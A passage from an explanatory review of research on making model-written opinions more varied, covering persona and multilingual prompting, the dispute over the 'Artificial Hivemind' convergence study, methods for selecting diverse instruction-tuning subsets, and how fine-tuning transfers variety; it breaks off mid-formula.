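Personas made the wording slightly more varied in the two large models, Llama and DeepSeek, but not in smaller ones, and extra detail in the personas had no noticeable benefit. Limiting answers to roughly the length of a human response increased variety more than personas did for Llama, and about as much for DeepSeek. An embedding-based measure of diversity hardly changed. Kambhatla and colleagues did not score quality.

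Their design also doesn't closely match the proposal. Each score covers answers to 100 different requests, with one persona per request, so it measures how repetitive a whole dataset is, but not how much 100 personas would disagree about the same question.

A model can also write requests for instruction tuning based on what different personas might ask. Kambhatla and colleagues compared two such datasets with two written by people, and found that the persona-based requests were less varied on all five measures.

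### Writing in another language

Wang and colleagues put the same contested question to a model under several personas, and compared the results with those from prompting in several languages. In their multilingual method, the developer writes a version of the question for each language, with a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and translates it into that language. The model answers each version separately. Another model then translates the answers back into English so that the developer can combine them. An enhanced version of the prompt also gives the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

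This is the only experiment here that measured variety of viewpoint directly. Each question was a statement of a social norm with four possible answers, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each for a different reason. Wang and colleagues collected three answers per statement and calculated how evenly they were spread, from 0 (all the same) to 1.

| Prompting method | GPT-4o, agree or disagree | GPT-4o, reason | Llama 3.3 70B, agree or disagree | Llama 3.3 70B, reason |
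|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Higher temperature | 0.128 | 0.161 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Random personas | 0.150 | 0.166 | 0.122 | 0.135 |
| English with cultural details | 0.245 | 0.280 | 0.170 | 0.280 |
| Three languages with cultural details | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.222 | 0.304 |

Personas roughly doubled GPT-4o's scores, and the multilingual prompts more than tripled them. Most of the gain from the multilingual prompts came from their cultural details, since the same details in English did nearly as well. The random personas described professions and personality traits but not culture, so personas with more varied backgrounds might do better than this comparison suggests.

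Even the best scores are low. With three answers per statement, a score of 0.247 means the answers split between agreeing and disagreeing on only about a quarter of the statements. Wang and colleagues chose statements that 25% to 75% of human annotators agreed with. Three annotators picked at random would split on 56% to 75% of such statements, so GPT-4o's answers split less than half as often as people's would. Answers chosen from fixed options also can't contain new reasons, and GPT-4o wrote the options.

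To check quality, Wang and colleagues gave the models maths problems. Accuracy fell by around 5% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B and stayed almost the same for GPT-4o mini. They also checked a sample of the Chinese names from their step-by-step recall task. When the prompt was in Chinese, 92 of 105 names belonged to real people in the right profession, compared with 77 of 105 when it was in English with a Chinese cue. They did not test whether the opinions given in Chinese resemble those of Chinese speakers.

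### Choosing a model for each question

A developer can also keep the same prompt and change the model. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models on requests from real users and found that none was best for every request. The best single model had a diversity coverage of 23.8%, while picking the best model for each request would have given 33.0%.

Trying all 18 models on each request to find the best one takes a lot of compute, so they trained a router to predict it. They collected every model's answers to 700 requests and recorded which model did best on each. They then trained a small classifier for each model to estimate, from the request alone, how likely that model was to do best. A new request, such as "Is it rude to leave a party early? List all the possible answers you can think of", goes to the model with the highest estimate.

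The router raised diversity coverage from 23.8% to 26.3% by improving the quality of the answers, not their variety. Out of 50 answers, it gave 38.1 distinct ones with an average quality of 3.6, while the best single model, which has only a billion parameters, gave 42.6 with an average quality of 3.0. A developer who plans to filter out weak opinions later might therefore prefer the small model. The router also has to suit the prompt. When Liu and colleagues used a router trained on lists to request one answer at a time, it did worse than the best single model.

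### Choosing ideas at random

In Gacha Decoding, a method by Geng and colleagues, a random number generator makes the random choices instead of the language model. The model first names a few decisions that will shape the answer. It lists options for the first decision, and the generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision given that choice, and writes the answer once every decision is made. For an opinion about leaving a party, the decisions might be the stance, the speaker's relationship to the host, and the value at stake. A prompt for the last decision could be: "The speaker thinks it is rude and is the host's sister. List ten different values she might appeal to."

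On everyday chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers from Gacha Decoding were as varied as 256 from plain lists. About 23 matched 256 from persona prompting, and about 12 matched 256 from verbalized sampling. These counts include only finished answers, and each one requires several rounds of listing options, so the method reduces computation by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of answers. The scores measure variety of meaning among answers above a quality threshold. Geng and colleagues did not test opinions on contested questions.

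The generator gives every option the same chance, so a fringe stance comes up as often as a popular one if the model lists both. To match the distribution of opinions in a population, a developer would have to weight the options using survey data.

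## Do different models really give the same answers?

A developer who wants more varied opinions could combine the output of several models, but this only helps if the models differ. If five models all give the same favourite answer 80% of the time, that answer also makes up 80% of the combined data, but if each model has a different favourite, each favourite's share could be as low as 16%. Mixing did help in the essay study by Kim and colleagues, where five models together covered far more of people's arguments than any one of them alone. But other researchers have found models to be very similar, and researchers disagree about how to measure that similarity.

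### The Artificial Hivemind

Much of the dispute concerns *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. They assembled Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and tested models on 100 of them. The main results cover 25 models, each of which answered all 100 requests 50 times.

Jiang and colleagues compared the answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in the diversity scores above, so a higher number means less variety. They first compared each model's 50 answers to the same request, and the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of these sets. They also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that is meant to allow high temperatures without producing nonsense. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8.

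Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so this is weaker evidence that models from different developers converge.

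The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

They also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that developers who collect synthetic data from several models may overestimate how much variety they are getting. They suggest shared training data and training on other models' output as possible reasons for the convergence, but they do not establish the cause.

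### What would count as a high similarity?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without an estimate of what the score would be if the models were not converging. Jiang and colleagues randomly paired answers to different requests and found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, so 0.8 looks very high by comparison.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that random pairs are too weak a baseline. For example, two people might say of leaving a party early, "It's rude, because the host went to a lot of trouble" and "It's fine, because guests get tired." These opinions disagree and give different reasons, but both are short English sentences about parties, so they would be much more similar to each other than either would be to a description of an iPhone case. Answers written by people would also be more similar than random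 pairs, so this result does not show that models converge.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They took the answers from 43 of the original study's models and identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and paired answers from different groups. For each of 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers and label the main idea of each answer. The last row of the table gives the original study's figures for min-p sampling.

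| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model, any ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

Similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair shares an idea and another does not, the first has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.7 is almost useless for detecting convergence, because more than half of the pairs with different ideas exceed it. A threshold of 0.8 works better, but 20% to 32% of those pairs still exceed it.

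Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. The original study's pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this as a real residual effect, but its meaning is unclear, because any collection of answers in which some ideas recur will score higher than pairs chosen for having different ideas, and people repeat each other's ideas too. The comparison also provides little evidence about mixing models, because the 61% figure comes from pairs written by a single model.

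The count of eight models is similarly hard to interpret. If the 50 answers were drawn at random from all 1,250, each of the 25 models would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent, so we would expect about 21.9 models to appear (25 × 0.875). Eight is closer to the one model expected under complete separation than to the 21.9 expected under complete mixing, but nobody knows what count 25 truly varied writers would produce.

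### Two clusters or one?

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time-metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models. Three clustering methods produced 11, 14 and 31 groups from the 750 answers, rather than two. The two-dimensional plot didn't show most of the structure, because two dimensions capture only about a third of the variation in these embeddings.

The number of groups depends heavily on the clustering method, so reading the answers is more informative. Claude Fable 5 labelled what time was compared to in each of the new answers and in 2,150 answers from the 43 original models. An answer could contain several comparisons, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

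| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The original description was wrong, but correcting it does not make the models look more varied. One metaphor, the river, dominates, followed by a long tail of rare ones. Most of the tail in the new answers comes from five models that often listed several metaphors when asked for one. Of the 37 things that time was compared to, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, compared with 2 for two equally common clusters. This fits the earlier finding that models produce more variety when they write lists.

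Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, and time had the least variety within each model and the third least when they pooled all the models. The most common idea accounted for 68% of a sample of the metaphors about time, but 23% of those about nature. The benefit of mixing models therefore probably varies between questions. Neither study tested contested questions.

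Jiang and colleagues have since changed some of the wording that their critics quote. In one caption, they replaced "just two primary clusters" with a reference to two regions that stand out in the plot, and they describe the random pairs as "not a matched baseline".

### Does the remedy have to come from training?

The two groups also disagreed about remedies. Because min-p sampling left so much repetition, Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, especially since they see no good evidence that min-p increases diversity. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* treats both sampling methods and training as part of the solution.

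Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new prompt wordings on all 12 topics to show that prompts can make a difference. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five increased variety on most embedding-based measures. With the poet prompt, the number of dimensions that the pooled embeddings effectively used rose from 44 to 120.

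The ideas changed less than the embeddings. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. The share of answers that Claude could not classify roughly doubled, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality. A developer who judged these prompts by embeddings alone would probably overestimate how many new ideas the prompts produced.

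Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the Artificial Hivemind is real. They found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, in line with the original study, but they think the most important missing evidence is a set of human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the metaphor that models use most may also be the one people use most. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

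### Adding people to the comparison

An earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), did include people, though with different tasks. It gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. One test asked for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. The average cosine distance between two respondents' lists of uses was 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models. For one-word uses alone, the distances were 0.850 and 0.708. The gap was about half as large, so some of the models' apparent similarity came from how they phrase and structure their answers, but much of it remained. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible, and promising a $200 reward, raised their distance to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

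Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, come closer to the comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and chose only prompts that at least three people had answered. They then had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times. The average similarities were:

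| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from two models were therefore more alike than answers from two people, but less alike than two answers from one model. The gap between one model and different people was 0.200, and switching to a second model closed 0.107 of it, or slightly more than half. Switching models increased variety on all 390 prompts. By this measure, mixing models is worth doing, but it does not replace a group of people.

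Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text outside English. Different models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people were more alike, but it is one of the languages the models translate into worst, so some of the models' variety there may be garbled text.

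The study only partly fills the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues identified. Three human answers per prompt are enough to estimate average similarity over 390 prompts, but too few to show which less common ideas the models miss. The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's, and one long answer can cover points that would otherwise be spread across several short ones.

Davey and colleagues tested whether length affected the gap between same-model answers and human ones by cutting every answer to 500 characters, and the gap barely changed. They did not repeat this test for answers from different models, which they measured with only one embedding model. The choice of embedding model could matter a good deal, since switching to another one reduced the same-model gap from 0.200 to 0.143. A reduction of the same size would remove more than half of the 0.093 gap between different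 models and different people.

The choice of models and prompts raises further doubts. Davey and colleagues tested only open models, and for five Qwen models they left the reasoning text in the answers they compared. They also chose prompts by the number of human replies, so some questions may have had a best answer that good models should agree on. The study makes it likely that open models' answers resemble each other more than people's do, but it cannot show how much of that resemblance is in the ideas.

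### Counting identical answers

One way to avoid the problems with embeddings is to ask for a single word and count exact matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Parikh compared 20 of the categories with an older survey in which American undergraduates listed members of each category, using only the first item on each person's list. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees, only 31% of people began with "oak". In 14 categories, Parikh could also count just the most frequent answer from each model, so that each model, like each person, contributed one answer. The effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally common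 answers that would give the same variety, was then about 2.2 for the more than 100 models and 8.9 for people.

This is the clearest evidence that models agree more than people do, but the test is very different from writing opinions. One-word answers leave no room for reasons, and most of the categories have an obvious typical member. The survey dates from around 2004, and its participants made lists while the models gave single answers. Countries were an exception, as 66% of the students named the United States, while the models hardly ever did and named Japan, France, Canada and others instead. People who share a background can give uniform answers, which is a reason to choose the human comparison group carefully.

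Models that avoid the most common answer often agree on the second most common one. When models were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Similarly, in an earlier round with 44 models, "durian" and "rambutan" made up 78% of the answers to "Name an unusual fruit." A developer who asks several models for an unusual opinion may therefore get the same one from most of them.

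When they judge a text, models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares what models and people pick out as important in a text. The models agreed with each other several times more than with the readers. A developer who uses several models as annotators could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the labels are right.

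### Which models add the most variety?

Some combinations of models should work better than others. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers, in bits, where one extra bit means the answers were half as likely. Models from the major American labs averaged 1.54 bits, while models that hobbyists and small companies had tuned to have a particular character averaged 2.50. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 5.30, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. Some of these were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, but Parikh judged 15 of a sample of 22 to be valid.

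Models from the same family also shared more rare answers than chance would explain, so a developer probably gains more diversity by adding a model from a different family than by adding another version of the same one. Of the 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave less conventional answers without it.

Parikh traced some of the convergence to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using open models with a published version from each stage of training. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. After SFT it did so 54% of the time, and later stages added little. Part of this increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base model already favoured the common answers. Among the most popular answers in each category, it assigned the highest probability to the most common one in 68% of categories. A developer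 could therefore add some variety by including base models, but they share many of the same preferences.

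## How is a varied subset chosen from a large pool of instructions?

Many opinions will repeat each other, whether they come from one model or several, so the developer has to choose which to keep. Most research on this choice concerns general instruction tuning. Researchers start with a pool of tens of thousands of requests, each with one response, and look for a fixed number of examples that are both good and varied. They can't train a model on every possible subset, so they select one with a quicker rule, then train a model on it to see how well the rule worked.

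Selecting for quality conflicts with selecting for variety. The k examples with the highest quality scores may be near-copies of each other, while the k most unusual examples may include many poor ones.

### Sampling from clusters

One approach is to turn each instruction into an embedding and sort the embeddings into groups, usually with k-means. The algorithm starts with a set number of centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The developer then takes examples from every group, so that no single topic fills the subset.

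The quotas can be equal or proportional to group size. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 examples from a pool of 50,000 that k-means has sorted into 1,000 groups. Equal quotas take 10 examples from each group, which favours coverage. Proportional quotas keep the balance of the pool by taking a fifth of each group, so a group of 500 supplies 100 examples and a group of 50 supplies 10. Neither method determines which examples to take within a group, so developers usually combine clustering with a quality score.

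### Greedy selection with a similarity limit

A greedy method goes down a ranked list and takes each example unless it is too similar to one already chosen. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, use this rule. If S is the set of examples chosen so far, candidate i gets in only if

max cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) < τ, taken over all j in S,

where eᵢ is the embedding of the candidate's request and τ is a threshold. Selection stops when S contains k examples.

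Han and Huang's ranking score measures how useful an example is as a demonstration. They put the example in the prompt before a related request and calculate how much more likely the model becomes to produce the known response. Improvements count for more when the request is less similar to the example.

Here is the rule at work on five requests with invented scores and similarities, where k is 3 and τ is 0.8:

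| Request | Score | Similarity to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write an email declining a party invitation | 0.95 | – | – | – | – |
| B. Write an email turning down an invitation to a party | 0.93 | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| C. Explain how vaccines work | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.14 | – | – |
| D. Is it rude to leave a party early? | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.12 | – |
| E. Convert five miles to kilometres | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

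A goes in first. The rule rejects B because its similarity to A is 0.94. C and D both pass, which fills the subset before E is considered. Without the similarity limit, the subset would be A, B and C, even though A and B are almost the same email. With a stricter threshold of 0.5, D would fail for being too similar to A, and E would take its place despite having the lowest score.

Farthest-point selection uses no quality score. At each step, it adds the example that is least similar to its closest match in the subset. Starting from A, it would add E and then C. This favours outliers, which are often bad examples. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, removed all examples shorter than 256 tokens before selection, because short examples were often both poor and unlike the rest.

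Han and Huang tested the similarity limit by selecting 10% of each of two pools, with and without the limit. Alpaca-GPT4 contains about 52,000 model-written requests with responses from GPT-4, and WizardLM contains about 70,000 requests that a model had rewritten to make them harder. A language model then compared the answers of a model trained on each subset with those of a model trained on the whole pool. A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses, and 1.2 means that wins exceeded losses by 20% of the test requests.

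| Pool and model | With similarity limit | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral 7B | 1.261 | 1.198 |
| WizardLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.169 | 1.154 |
| WizardLM, Mistral 7B | 1.308 | 1.239 |

The limit helped every time, but at least 70% of the advantage over the whole pool remained without it. The ranking score may not account for all of that remaining advantage, since Han and Huang did not include a random 10% of the pool in this comparison.

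### Signals from inside the model

The embeddings in these methods often come from a separate model, which may not distinguish examples in the way that matters for the model being trained. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the activity of a language model's neurons, the individual numbers it computes at each layer. It runs every request through a small Llama model and records which neurons in five chosen layers exceed a threshold that only about 0.3% of activation values pass. Each set of neurons that are active together becomes a tag. For example, one tag appears when a request asks for a description, and another when it involves maths.

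Bai and colleagues discard rare tags as noise. For each remaining combination of tag and activation strength, they keep the request with the most tags. The subset therefore covers every common pattern and favours complex requests.

Training Llama 2 7B on the 15% of Alpaca-GPT4 that this method selected improved its results on six benchmarks by an average of 5.1% over training on the whole pool, compared with 3.2% for the best competing method. About half of the 5.1% comes from a single coding test, on which the model solved four more of the 164 problems. On WizardLM, also with 15% of the pool, the average improvement was only 0.3%. The main comparison does not include a random subset.

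Other methods use a model's internal signals to find relevant examples instead of varied ones. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) record neuron activity on examples of a target skill, such as mathematical reasoning, and select requests that produce similar activity. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) select examples whose internal representations resemble those of test questions.

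### Scoring a request by the spread of its answers

Many selection methods score an example by how well the model predicts its one reference response. This makes little sense for an open-ended request, because the model may give a higher probability to a different but equally good answer. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model answer each request five times at a high temperature and measures how widely the answers vary. Of the methods covered here, this one is the most clearly relevant to opinions, since it is the only one that uses several answers to the same request.

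The score has two parts. Each answer becomes an embedding of length 1, calculated from the model's own last four layers, and μ is the average of the five embeddings. The spread is

D = 1 − ‖μ‖²,

which is 0 when all five answers have the same embedding. For five answers, D works out to 0.8 times their mean pairwise cosine distance. It therefore has the same defect as that measure, which can be high when the answers merely alternate between two versions.

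The other part, I, corrects for this by measuring the share of the variation that lies outside the single direction in which the answers vary most. The final score is 0.6D + 0.4I. Li and colleagues sort the requests into 1,000 clusters and take the highest-scoring requests from each, with proportional quotas.

The correction works against contested questions, because a request whose answers form two opposing camps scores lower than one with the same D and many kinds of answer. Suppose three answers say that leaving a party early is rude, two say that it isn't, and the answers on each side are identical. If the two sides are 0.5 apart, D is 0.24. All the variation lies along one line, so I is 0 and the score is 0.14. If another request gets five different answers, each at distance 0.3 from every other, D is again 0.24, but I is 0.75 and the score is 0.44. Real answers on the same side would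 differ somewhat, which would narrow the gap, but the request with many kinds of answer would still score higher.

A wide spread of answers can also mean that the model is unsure of the one right answer. The selected subset had a larger share of maths problems and questions that require a choice between options than the whole of Alpaca-GPT4, and a smaller share of writing requests. Li and colleagues see this as a strength, because disagreement on such questions shows where the model has something to learn. But a maths problem with five different answers is of no use in a collection of opinions. The method might also miss a contested question if the model keeps giving the same typical answer.

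The method selects only requests. After scoring, Li and colleagues train the new model on the single response the pool already contains for each selected request, not on the five sampled answers.

### Do the chosen subsets beat random ones?

Random selection is a surprisingly strong baseline. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks and can be compared only within a row.

| Selection method | Pool and budget | Model trained | Random subset | Whole pool | Best competing method | This method |
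|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer divergence | Alpaca-GPT4, 10,000 of 52,002 | Llama 3 8B | 46.06 | 47.15 | 49.39 | 50.85 |
| Answer divergence | WizardLM, 10,000 of 70,000 | Llama 3 8B | 48.03 | 49.55 | 50.35 | 51.73 |
| Answer divergence | CoT (worked reasoning), 10,000 of 100,000 | Llama 3 8B | 38.65 | 40.22 | 44.30 | 45.11 |
| Answer divergence | Alpaca-GPT4, 10,000 of 52,002 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.76 | 64.02 | 68.05 | 69.06 |
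| Neuron activity for target skills | Alpaca-GPT4, 10% | Llama 2 7B | 35.69 | 36.03 | 37.16 | 37.20 |
| Similarity to test questions | Ling 2.0, 70,000 of 2 million | Ling-mini-2.0 16B | 82.58 | 83.25 | 82.60 | 83.96 |

The random subset scored at most 1.6 points below the whole pool, and with Qwen it scored 2.7 points above. Some published selection methods did worse than random selection. On WizardLM with Llama 3, five of the seven methods that Li and colleagues used for comparison scored below the random subset.

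Random selection can also fail badly. Han and Huang trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions and answers and tested it on the medical part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The model scored 45.7% when trained on a random 30% of the data, 65.3% when trained on the 30% they selected, and 71.3% when trained on the full set.

Answer divergence has the largest lead over random selection in the table, but it depends heavily on its settings. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3, using only D or only I lowered the score from 50.85 to below 44, worse than random. Sorting the requests into 200 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 also gave results slightly below random, as did sampling ten answers instead of five. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks as their main results, so the 50.85 may be somewhat inflated, but the same settings also did best on the other pools and with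 Qwen.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of variety. The last two methods in the table select for relevance and still beat random selection. The benchmarks also test reasoning, knowledge and coding, where most questions have a right answer. A model trained on a subset with extra maths problems should do well on them whether or not the subset is more varied.

### Which kinds of variety go with better performance?

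Yang, Nan and colleagues tested the link between variety and performance more directly. From a pool of chatbot conversations and model-written requests, they built training sets of 10,000 examples using clustering, farthest-point selection, a similarity limit and random choice. They added sets from single sources and sets full of deliberate duplicates, for a total of 53. They trained Llama 3 8B on each set and had GPT-4 grade the answers on two tests, MT-bench and AlpacaEval. They also ran a smaller round with Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets.

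They compared these grades with 11 existing measures of diversity and a new one, NovelSum. Correlations for some of the measures were:

| Measure of the training set | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

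NovelSum adds up each example's distances to all the others, after dividing the distance to the nearest neighbour by 1, to the second nearest by 2, and so on. Near-copies therefore affect the score much more than distant examples. With these weights, the ten different opinions in the earlier example score higher than five copies each of two opinions, because each text contributes 1.41 instead of 0.75. NovelSum also increases distances in crowded regions of the embedding space, such as maths and code, where examples that look alike may still teach different things.

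The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how much variety matters. The worst results came from sets with only 100 distinct examples and from single sources such as Dolly, which a company's employees wrote. Those sources differ from the main pool in quality as well as variety. When the examples all came from the main pool, the differences were much smaller:

| Selection method (Llama 3 8B) | MT-bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval, % |
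|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.5 |
| Similarity limit | 6.17 | 72.6 |
| Farthest-point | 6.33 | 75.3 |
| K-means clusters | 6.33 | 75.5 |
| Greedy choice by NovelSum | 6.47 | 78.1 |

The similarity limit did no better than random selection on one test and worse on the other, although with Qwen it clearly beat random selection. The limit may exclude too many useful examples from crowded regions. Opinions on a single question form a very crowded region, so a measure that allows for crowding might suit them better, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

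These experiments compare whole examples, but the proposal to train on varied opinions depends on variety in the responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Macro to Micro*, looked at requests and responses separately. They collected 117,000 requests and had one model rewrite all the responses to keep their quality similar. They built sets of 10,000 examples that ranged from the least to the most varied in topic, in tags (short labels for things like subject and intention) or in tokens. They trained Llama 2 7B on each set, and another model judged its answers on a scale where a model trained on a random set scores 50.

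According to lines fitted to the results, going from the least to the most varied set changed the score by this many points:

| What varied | In requests | In responses |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | +5.4 |

With 30,000 examples, varied tokens in the responses raised the score by about 10 points. Scores were also higher with longer responses, but the benefit of varied tokens remained when all the sets had responses of about 500 tokens.

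This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, because an opinion is a response. But varied tokens are a form of lexical diversity, and the responses answered different requests. The findings also fit poorly with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that more varied wording was associated with slightly worse performance. In this experiment, the average embedding distance between responses correlated at −0.44 with the score, so a developer cannot assume that a higher diversity score means better training data.

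### What happens to a dissenting opinion?

Some of these methods would fail on opinions. Han and Huang's rule compares requests, and ten opinions on whether it is rude to leave a party early all answer the same request. Their similarity would be exactly 1, so the rule would keep the highest-scoring opinion and reject the other nine, regardless of their content. Answer divergence and Bai and colleagues' neuron tags also depend only on the request, so they would be the same for all ten opinions.

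The developer would therefore have to compare the opinions themselves, but embeddings represent topics better than stances. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested embedding models on finding arguments that support or attack a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong recent model, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved in one test were on the right topic but took the wrong side, even though the query stated which side to look for. If a claim had equal numbers of arguments on both sides, a search that ignored stance would be wrong about half the time.

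Negation causes similar trouble. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that in about 52% of cases, averaged across embedding models, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to the sentence it was paired with in a standard similarity test.

A similarity limit could therefore treat "It's rude to leave early when the host has cooked" and "It isn't rude to leave early, even when the host has cooked" as duplicates. In a small test on short texts that were not opinions, Frias (2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*) found that a widely available redundancy filter dropped the disagreeing text 20% to 90% of the time. The same would probably happen to opinions, though this is an inference.

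The greedy rule keeps whichever text has the higher score. If the score comes from a reward model that gives typical text higher scores, the rule would tend to remove the less common view. The similarity threshold is also hard to set. In the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind, answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, so a threshold that works for a pool of unrelated requests could remove many distinct opinions.

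None of the selection studies here measured how many viewpoints a subset contained, or whether training on it made a model's answers more varied in viewpoint. MT-bench and AlpacaEval include open-ended requests, but they grade the quality of answers, not how varied they are. Yang and colleagues leave creative writing to future work.

Training embedding models on pairs of opposing arguments could help. When Sparacino and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, its stance errors fell from 39.7% to 2%. On another test set, however, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side but were about a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

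A developer could more simply separate the opinions by stance and apply the similarity limit only within each side. Criteria-based prompting already supplies a stance and a few named values with every opinion, so the developer could set a quota for each combination. "It's rude, because the host has cooked" would then take a place only from other opinions that cite the host's effort, not from the opinion that guests should leave when they are tired.

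## Does a fine-tuned model inherit the sameness of its training data?

Varied opinions are useful as training data only if the model trained on them also gives varied answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training data, so the model's answers should become about as varied or uniform as the data. But the number of training examples is limited, and the model already gives some answers higher probability before fine-tuning, so its answers can end up more or less varied than the data.

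### How often do two answers coincide?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, then

C(p) = Σₐ p(a)².

Suppose 50% of people say it is fine to leave a party early, 30% say it depends, and 20% say it is rude. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If a model gives these answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.665. The collision ratio R is the model's probability of agreement divided by the population's, here 0.665/0.38, or 1.75. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the population's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied.

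The ratio depends on the sample of data as well as on the model. Imagine training the same model many times on different samples of the same size, and call the average of the distributions it learns p + b, where b is the average error. The expected ratio is

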